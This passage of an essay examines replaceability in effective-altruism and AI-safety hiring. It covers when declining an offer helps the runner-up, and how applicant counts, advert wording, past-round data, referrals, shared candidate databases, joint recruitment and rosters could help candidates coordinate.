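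There are few first-hand accounts of people declining an offer purely for the runner-up's sake. Drescher and the commenter who made the strongest case for holding back describe avoiding applications, not turning down offers. Someone who declined for this reason might never hear how the replacement performed, and might not want to reveal that a colleague was the second choice.

The closest detailed account is by an animal-welfare researcher who refused to commit to a job in advance. An organisation that hoped to guide Indian philanthropists' giving would let the researcher continue to the third stage of hiring only if they agreed to accept an offer, which was likely to follow. The researcher had four other applications under way and compared the options in terms of extra donations to a favourite charity. They estimated that a year in the job was worth about $12,800, including their own donations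 and their advantage over the second-best hire. Refusing was worth about $15,300, allowing for the chance of getting one of the other jobs.

About three-quarters of the second figure came from one application, to manage a grantmaking fund. The researcher estimated a one in 18 chance of getting the job, and assumed that, compared with the next candidate, they would direct 20% more of the fund's relevant grants to work as good as the favourite charity's. With a 15% advantage, the two options would have been about equal. A reader found an error in the first version of the calculation, and correcting it reduced the ratio between the options from 1.67 to 1.20.

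The calculation counted the second-best hire's work in each job but not what that person would do otherwise, so it left out o2. The researcher acknowledged other reasons, including doubts about whether the organisation's projects did any good. Those doubts concern the value of the job itself and would have justified refusing it even if nobody else had wanted it. The researcher decided to look for better work, and used replaceability mainly to discount the value of each job.

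If the two finalists have equally good alternatives, declining the offer helps only if the runner-up would do the job better. A candidate's general feeling of not being good enough is weak evidence of that, since the runner-up may feel the same. The employer has compared the two finalists, and a candidate who declines because of this feeling overrides that comparison without making another.

A candidate may know of a specific weakness that the employer missed, such as that a friend wrote most of their work test. This could change the ranking, and the candidate can tell the employer before deciding whether to accept. The employer, which knows both candidates, can then choose the runner-up if it prefers them. If it still wants the first candidate, the weakness is no longer a reason to think it has made a mistake.

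## What would help candidates coordinate?

Candidates who hold back usually don't know who else is applying, how good the others are, or what the others would do without the job. Someone with an offer can ask the employer about the runner-up, but by then everyone else has decided whether to apply. The table shows what each proposed remedy could add.

| Remedy | Who else is applying | How good they are | What they would do otherwise |
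|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant counts | The number only | Nothing | Nothing |
| Clearer adverts | Nothing | The standard they have to meet | Nothing |
| Data from past rounds | A rough forecast | How many usually get far | Nothing |
| Referrals | Nothing | Nothing | Better options for the runner-up |
| Shared databases and joint recruitment | Visible to employers | Partly visible to employers | Better options for the runner-up |
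| Rosters of assessed candidates | How many are ready to be hired | They have met the standard | Better options, if employers share the roster |

Referrals and shared databases can help employers find good work for the people they narrowly reject. If employers did this reliably, candidates would have less reason to worry about displacing those people, even though candidates would learn very little from the referrals and databases themselves.

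### Showing how many people have applied

The simplest remedy is to show the number of applicants next to the job. LinkedIn tested this on 2.3 million people over 16 days in March 2012. It showed a random quarter of them how many people had started or finished an application for each job they opened. Gee (2016), in *The More You Know*, found that this made people 3.5% more likely to finish an application, a tiny absolute change from about 2.5% of people to 2.6%. The effect was larger for women, and for men alone it was too small to distinguish from zero.

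The size of the number made no consistent difference. Gee suspects that any extra information made people less uneasy about applying, which fits with the effect tending to be larger for newer LinkedIn users. But people may also have reacted in opposite ways. In a follow-up survey, 50% said they would use the number to avoid competition, 22% to find popular jobs and 27% to reduce uncertainty.

Fradkin, Bhole and Horton (2026), in *Competition avoidance vs. herding in job search*, found a clearer pattern in three experiments on Facebook's job board. They concluded that job seekers mostly avoid competition and don't treat popularity as a sign of a good job. Showing the number of earlier applicants raised total applications by 0.6%, and applications to jobs with fewer than five applicants by 3.8%, according to an earlier draft, *Information About Vacancy Competition Redirects Job Search* (2021).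 Applications to some of the most crowded jobs fell. The researchers found no sign that the redirected applications did worse with employers.

The two sites showed the number at different moments, which probably explains much of the difference. LinkedIn users saw it only after opening an advert, while Facebook users saw it in the list of jobs and could choose a less crowded one. An AI safety job board that wanted to spread applicants out should therefore show the number in its list of jobs, as Facebook did. But most of the Facebook jobs didn't require a degree, and neither experiment could show whether employers ended up with better staff.

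A low application count gives an altruistic candidate two reasons to apply, since their chances are better and the employer may have nobody else. A high count is much harder to interpret because it doesn't measure the applicants' quality. The Centre for Effective Altruism once advertised for a product manager and received 52 applications. When it later advertised for another, some job boards outside the movement picked up the advert, and it received 113. A member of staff said the standard had hardly changed and that the person hired the first time would have been a top candidate the second time. A candidate going by the count would have thought themselves about twice as replaceable, although the main change was where the advert appeared.

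A more useful counter would show how many applicants had passed the first screen and how many the employer hoped to have. A candidate who saw "12 so far, and we would like 40" would know that the employer still wanted more people. The counter would work like the soft cap on applications described earlier, except that careless applications wouldn't count toward the total. Some people might wait until the last day to see whether they were needed, and employers could understate how many had passed to attract more applicants.

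Even a perfect counter would inform only part of the decision. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* that job sites should rank vacancies by combining what a person would gain from the job with their chance of getting it. For an altruistic candidate, the gain is the good they would do minus the good lost by displacing the runner-up, and a job site has no way to calculate that.

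### What employers write in adverts

The post about the bystander effect blamed adverts that stress hiring only the very best. But a high bar can mean that the job will stay empty if nobody reaches it, in which case a successful candidate displaces no one. De Santis (2026), in *80 000 hours is hiring for 6 roles*, describes a podcast production job that 80,000 Hours would fill only if it found a particularly strong fit. Although this condition may deter modest readers, it gives anyone worried about replaceability a reason to apply.

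Other adverts try to reassure people. Kairos, which runs AI safety training programmes, uses its *Head of Talent Operations* advert to encourage people to apply even if they are unsure whether they meet every qualification. 80,000 Hours' *Talent Database Lead* (2026) says the organisation doesn't expect anyone to be equally strong in every respect. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* welcomes "a wide range of applicants".

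Applicants may hear something less welcoming in person. In *On failing to get EA jobs*, Ávila reports that a GovAI representative said "It's so competitive it's probably not even worth applying". Ávila is a pseudonym, the remark is second-hand, and it dates from 2024 or earlier, so it may not reflect GovAI's policy then or now. The speaker may have wanted to save people time, but such a remark could deter strong candidates as well as weak ones. Ávila had 18 rejections when writing the post, 12 of them from organisations linked to effective altruism, and by June 2024 had received about nine more rejections and three acceptances.

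Encouraging everyone to apply also has drawbacks. Ávila complains that some employers tell people to apply when in doubt and then mostly hire people with PhDs. SPAR, a part-time research programme that Kairos runs, received 6,000 applications in a 2026 round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Kairos (2026) says the number of good applications rose, but more slowly than the total. A programme with that many applicants has less need to encourage candidates who are unsure whether to apply than a small organisation with 20 applicants.

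General encouragement may also fail to reach the people who most need it. *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which job seekers received suggested occupations. The suggestions increased applications to advertised jobs by 11% among optimistic job seekers, but had no such effect on pessimistic ones. The trial did not test the wording of adverts, so it only suggests that encouraging adverts might prompt optimistic candidates to apply rather than pessimistic ones.

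Employers could help candidates who think someone else would do the job by sharing a fact about the last hiring round. For example, an employer that planned to hire three people last year and found only one could add a sentence to its advert saying so. Phrases like "our bar is extremely high" and "please apply anyway" don't address these candidates' concern. The hiring figures would be more persuasive than encouragement because candidates could later check them.

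### Publishing what happened in past rounds

The Centre for Effective Altruism has published more of this information than most employers. Its figures cover 12 jobs advertised between January 2021 and April 2022. It was actively hiring for seven of them and only invited people to register interest in the other five. The seven hiring rounds averaged 54 applications each, and about half of the applicants got past the application form.

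The first of the two product manager rounds shows how quickly a field can shrink:

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Applied | 52 |
| Screening interview | 28 |
| Trial task | 20 |
| Interview with the staff who handle hiring | 7 |
| Work trial | 2 |
| Hired | 1 |

The successful candidate competed with 51 others at the start and one at the end. If the other finalist had taken another job or failed the trial, the centre might have had no replacement for the person it chose.

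The centre reported that it hired 2.4% of applicants in ordinary rounds, but a reader noticed that this left out a round in which it hired nobody. Including that round lowers the rate to 1.85%, which the centre agreed was the more useful number. For someone thinking about replaceability, the missing round is the most informative of the seven, because the job went unfilled even though the published averages imply that it attracted roughly 80 applications, more than most of the other rounds.

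The same reader disputed a claim that the centre was about as selective as technology companies hiring product managers. The centre had made an offer to one of 52 applicants, while the companies made offers to about one in 12. The centre removed the claim from its summary but still thought the difference might come from who applied and how widely it had advertised.

Everyone who received an offer in these rounds accepted, so the data include no case of what the centre does when its first choice says no. To help with that question, employers would need to publish how many people they planned to hire, how many they hired, how many other finalists they would have been willing to hire, and what they did after a refusal. In a small organisation, figures for a single round might reveal who the runner-up was, but combining several years of rounds would reduce that risk.

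Information about successful candidates' backgrounds is harder to publish well. Ávila asked for figures such as the share of a past cohort with PhDs, and commenters disagreed about whether these would mislead people. Suppose 600 people apply for 20 places and half of the successful ones have PhDs. If 300 of the applicants had PhDs, they were no more likely to get in than the others. If only 60 did, one in six of them got in, compared with one in 54 of the others. The share of successful candidates with PhDs is the same in both cases, so an employer should also publish the share among all applicants.

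One commenter objected that even this could put good people off. A PhD may correlate with success only because people who enjoy research tend to get one, in which case an applicant who already has the required skills would learn nothing from the comparison. Rather than suggest a typical profile, Pivotal (2026) describes a range of backgrounds, from first-year undergraduates to experienced professionals without degrees. This is reassuring but doesn't help applicants estimate their chances.

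### Referring people who nearly got the job

Employers can try to help the runner-up find other useful work, though they can't easily tell candidates what the runner-up would do otherwise. In the earlier example, the candidate would produce 10 in the role and 5 outside it, and the runner-up would produce 8 in the role and 1 outside it, so declining is better by 2 units. Suppose the employer refers the runner-up elsewhere, and that this could lead to a job worth 6, after allowing for whoever else might have taken it. If the runner-up's chance of getting that job is above 40%, accepting the original offer is better.

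*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests several low-effort ways to help rejected candidates. A rejection email could list similar programmes that are open, or tell people that they met the standard and missed out only because there were too few places. Another programme could invite them straight to interview. No organisation seems to have published how many people find work through referrals.

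Junior candidates probably get the least help. Kairos says that 80,000 Hours does well at finding senior staff but that nobody does the same for junior people. Kairos wants to do this itself, drawing on the more than 400 people in each SPAR round and the organisers of university groups. Many runners-up for popular fellowships are junior, so the people most likely to be displaced may have the weakest support.

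The work is also slow. In *Someone needs to fix talent in AI Safety, Please* (2026), Akshyae Singh, who directs an organisation that trains people to communicate about AI safety, describes looking for candidates among another organisation's applicants. Singh had to find a contact there, ask for the list, search it by hand and export the promising names. The applicants had all agreed to share their details, but they still had to fill in another form with some of the same questions.

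Many application forms include a box for agreeing to have information shared with other employers, and the 2026 review suggests employers could use it more. But ticking the box doesn't settle what employers may share. Ávila would let them pass on a CV but not test results or an employer's comments, so that one bad day doesn't affect every later application, and would have the permission expire after a year.

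### Shared databases

A candidate database lets an employer find people who applied elsewhere or haven't applied anywhere. 80,000 Hours runs one with more than 16,000 candidates. In one quarter of 2026, it searched for candidates for 79 organisations, which made contact more than 2,000 times with people it had suggested. De Santis reports that the service has helped place more than 40 people since 2025.

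80,000 Hours estimates a one in six chance that the person eventually hired is among those it recommends. About half of the people hired for the jobs it worked on were never in its database, and for its most important searches the share was closer to two-thirds. A capable person who doesn't apply therefore can't assume that a headhunter will find them. Candidates also can't assume that a runner-up in the database will soon get another job, because 40 placements is only about one for every 400 people listed. A runner-up should do much better than the average person listed, but nobody has published how much better.

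High Impact Professionals, which helps experienced workers move into socially useful jobs, runs a directory covering several causes. By late 2024 the directory listed over 3,000 people, and the organisation knew of 12 hires made through it. The true number is probably higher because not everyone reports back. In 2025 the directory grew to more than 4,500 people and 290 organisations.

The large number of other collections is part of the problem. *List of databases/job boards to source promising job candidates from* includes the records of more than a dozen organisations, such as those of past applicants to GovAI, SPAR, Pivotal and Open Philanthropy. To search them all, an employer would have to ask each organisation separately.

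Kairos is trying to connect such records through Talent Commons, a shared database that it was testing in 2026 with several organisations in the United States. Programmes could use it to refer promising participants and applicants. Candidates could see their full profile, add to it or leave the database. Kairos also hopes to use the database to build a single application system for research programmes. It has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for all its work over two years, but it has not yet reported any hires through the database.

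More useful records are harder to keep private. A CV is easy to share, but employers learn more from comments by people who have worked with the candidate. 80,000 Hours wants its new database manager to be able to explain where each piece of information came from, what permission covers it and what the person concerned would expect.

Even with a very good database, it would be hard to record what people would do without a particular job. If employers favoured applicants who would otherwise leave the field, applicants would have a reason to exaggerate how likely they were to leave. Someone who really might join a capabilities team would also be unwise to say so in a profile that safety organisations could read.

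### Recruiting together

Employers can also assess candidates together. Constellation, a Berkeley research centre that hosts AI safety organisations, advertised for people to review more than 10,000 applications and match the best candidates with several employers (*Talent Fellows / Contractors*). The reviewers use technical interviews, code reviews and reference calls. In 2026, Impact Ops, which provides operations support to charities, advertised on the Effective Altruism opportunities board for a specialist to run recruitment for AI safety organisations. Neither advert gives results, such as how many people found jobs who otherwise wouldn't have.

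Joint recruitment could solve part of the coordination problem without candidates having to think about one another. If two employers have the same first choice and both like the runner-up, a recruiter who sees both lists can try to place both people. If the employers worked separately, they might both make offers to the first choice and reject the runner-up.

Commenters on Ávila's post discussed a milder version, a common first application for many AI safety programmes. Its author compared it to the step in some courts where people must ask permission before filing a full appeal. Applicants who had little chance anywhere would find out early and save time. A staff member at BERI, a charity that supports AI safety research, said it had been discussing the idea, but doubted that one form could suit many organisations. One commenter had talked to hiring managers and found most of them in favour,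 but noted a concern that employers use the effort of a separate application to see who really wants the job. Another commenter proposed letting people apply widely but limiting the number of applications, as British universities do.

Differences in programmes' and employers' criteria are a serious obstacle. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that Astra and MATS look similar, but someone who suits one may not suit the other. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* adds that employers in the field lack agreed descriptions of what good work in a role looks like. Based on its interviews with employers, MATS proposed that research mentors evaluate their fellows in a standard format, which would make their opinions easier to compare. The commenters suggested running the common form alongside the ordinary applications for one cycle, paying people for the extra work, and checking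 whether the form would have rejected anyone the programmes accepted.

Employers that share a test also share its mistakes. Suppose three programmes each wrongly reject a good candidate half the time. All three will reject that person one time in eight if their mistakes are unrelated, but half the time if they rely on the same test result. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) studied over 3 million people who applied to employers using one company's assessment software, and found that some were rejected everywhere they applied, which it calls systemic rejection.

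Having employers keep their own interviews and share the scores is safer. If three interviews each have a validity of 0.42 and their errors are unrelated, averaging the scores raises the validity to about 0.63. The real gain would be smaller, because someone who interviews badly will probably do so each time. Runners-up would usually benefit from either kind of sharing, since they have just done well. Good candidates who did badly early on are the most likely to suffer, and they would need a way to take a new test.

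### Keeping a roster

A roster is a list of people whom an employer has already assessed and would be willing to hire when a post opens. It would show how replaceable a candidate is more directly than anything else here. If an employer with one vacancy has three suitable people on its roster, someone who declines will probably be replaced quickly, but if the roster is empty, the post may stay vacant.

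AI safety seems to have no large shared roster of this kind. The closest is High Impact Professionals' directory, which includes "Top Candidate" nominations. Organisations used the directory more in 2025.

It hasn't reported how many of those nominees found jobs. The Centre for Effective Altruism used its open invitations as a simpler waiting list. When it began a full search for a product manager, it contacted everyone who had registered interest and added those still looking for a job to the hiring round. Most still had to go through the assessment, so the list gave the centre more applicants but not a ready replacement.

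Rosters also go out of date, because the strongest people on them are the most likely to find other work. An employer would have to check every few months who was still available and reassess people whose skills had changed. Sharing the roster would help runners-up find jobs sooner, but the employer that paid for the assessments might then lose its replacements sooner, which gives it a reason not to share.
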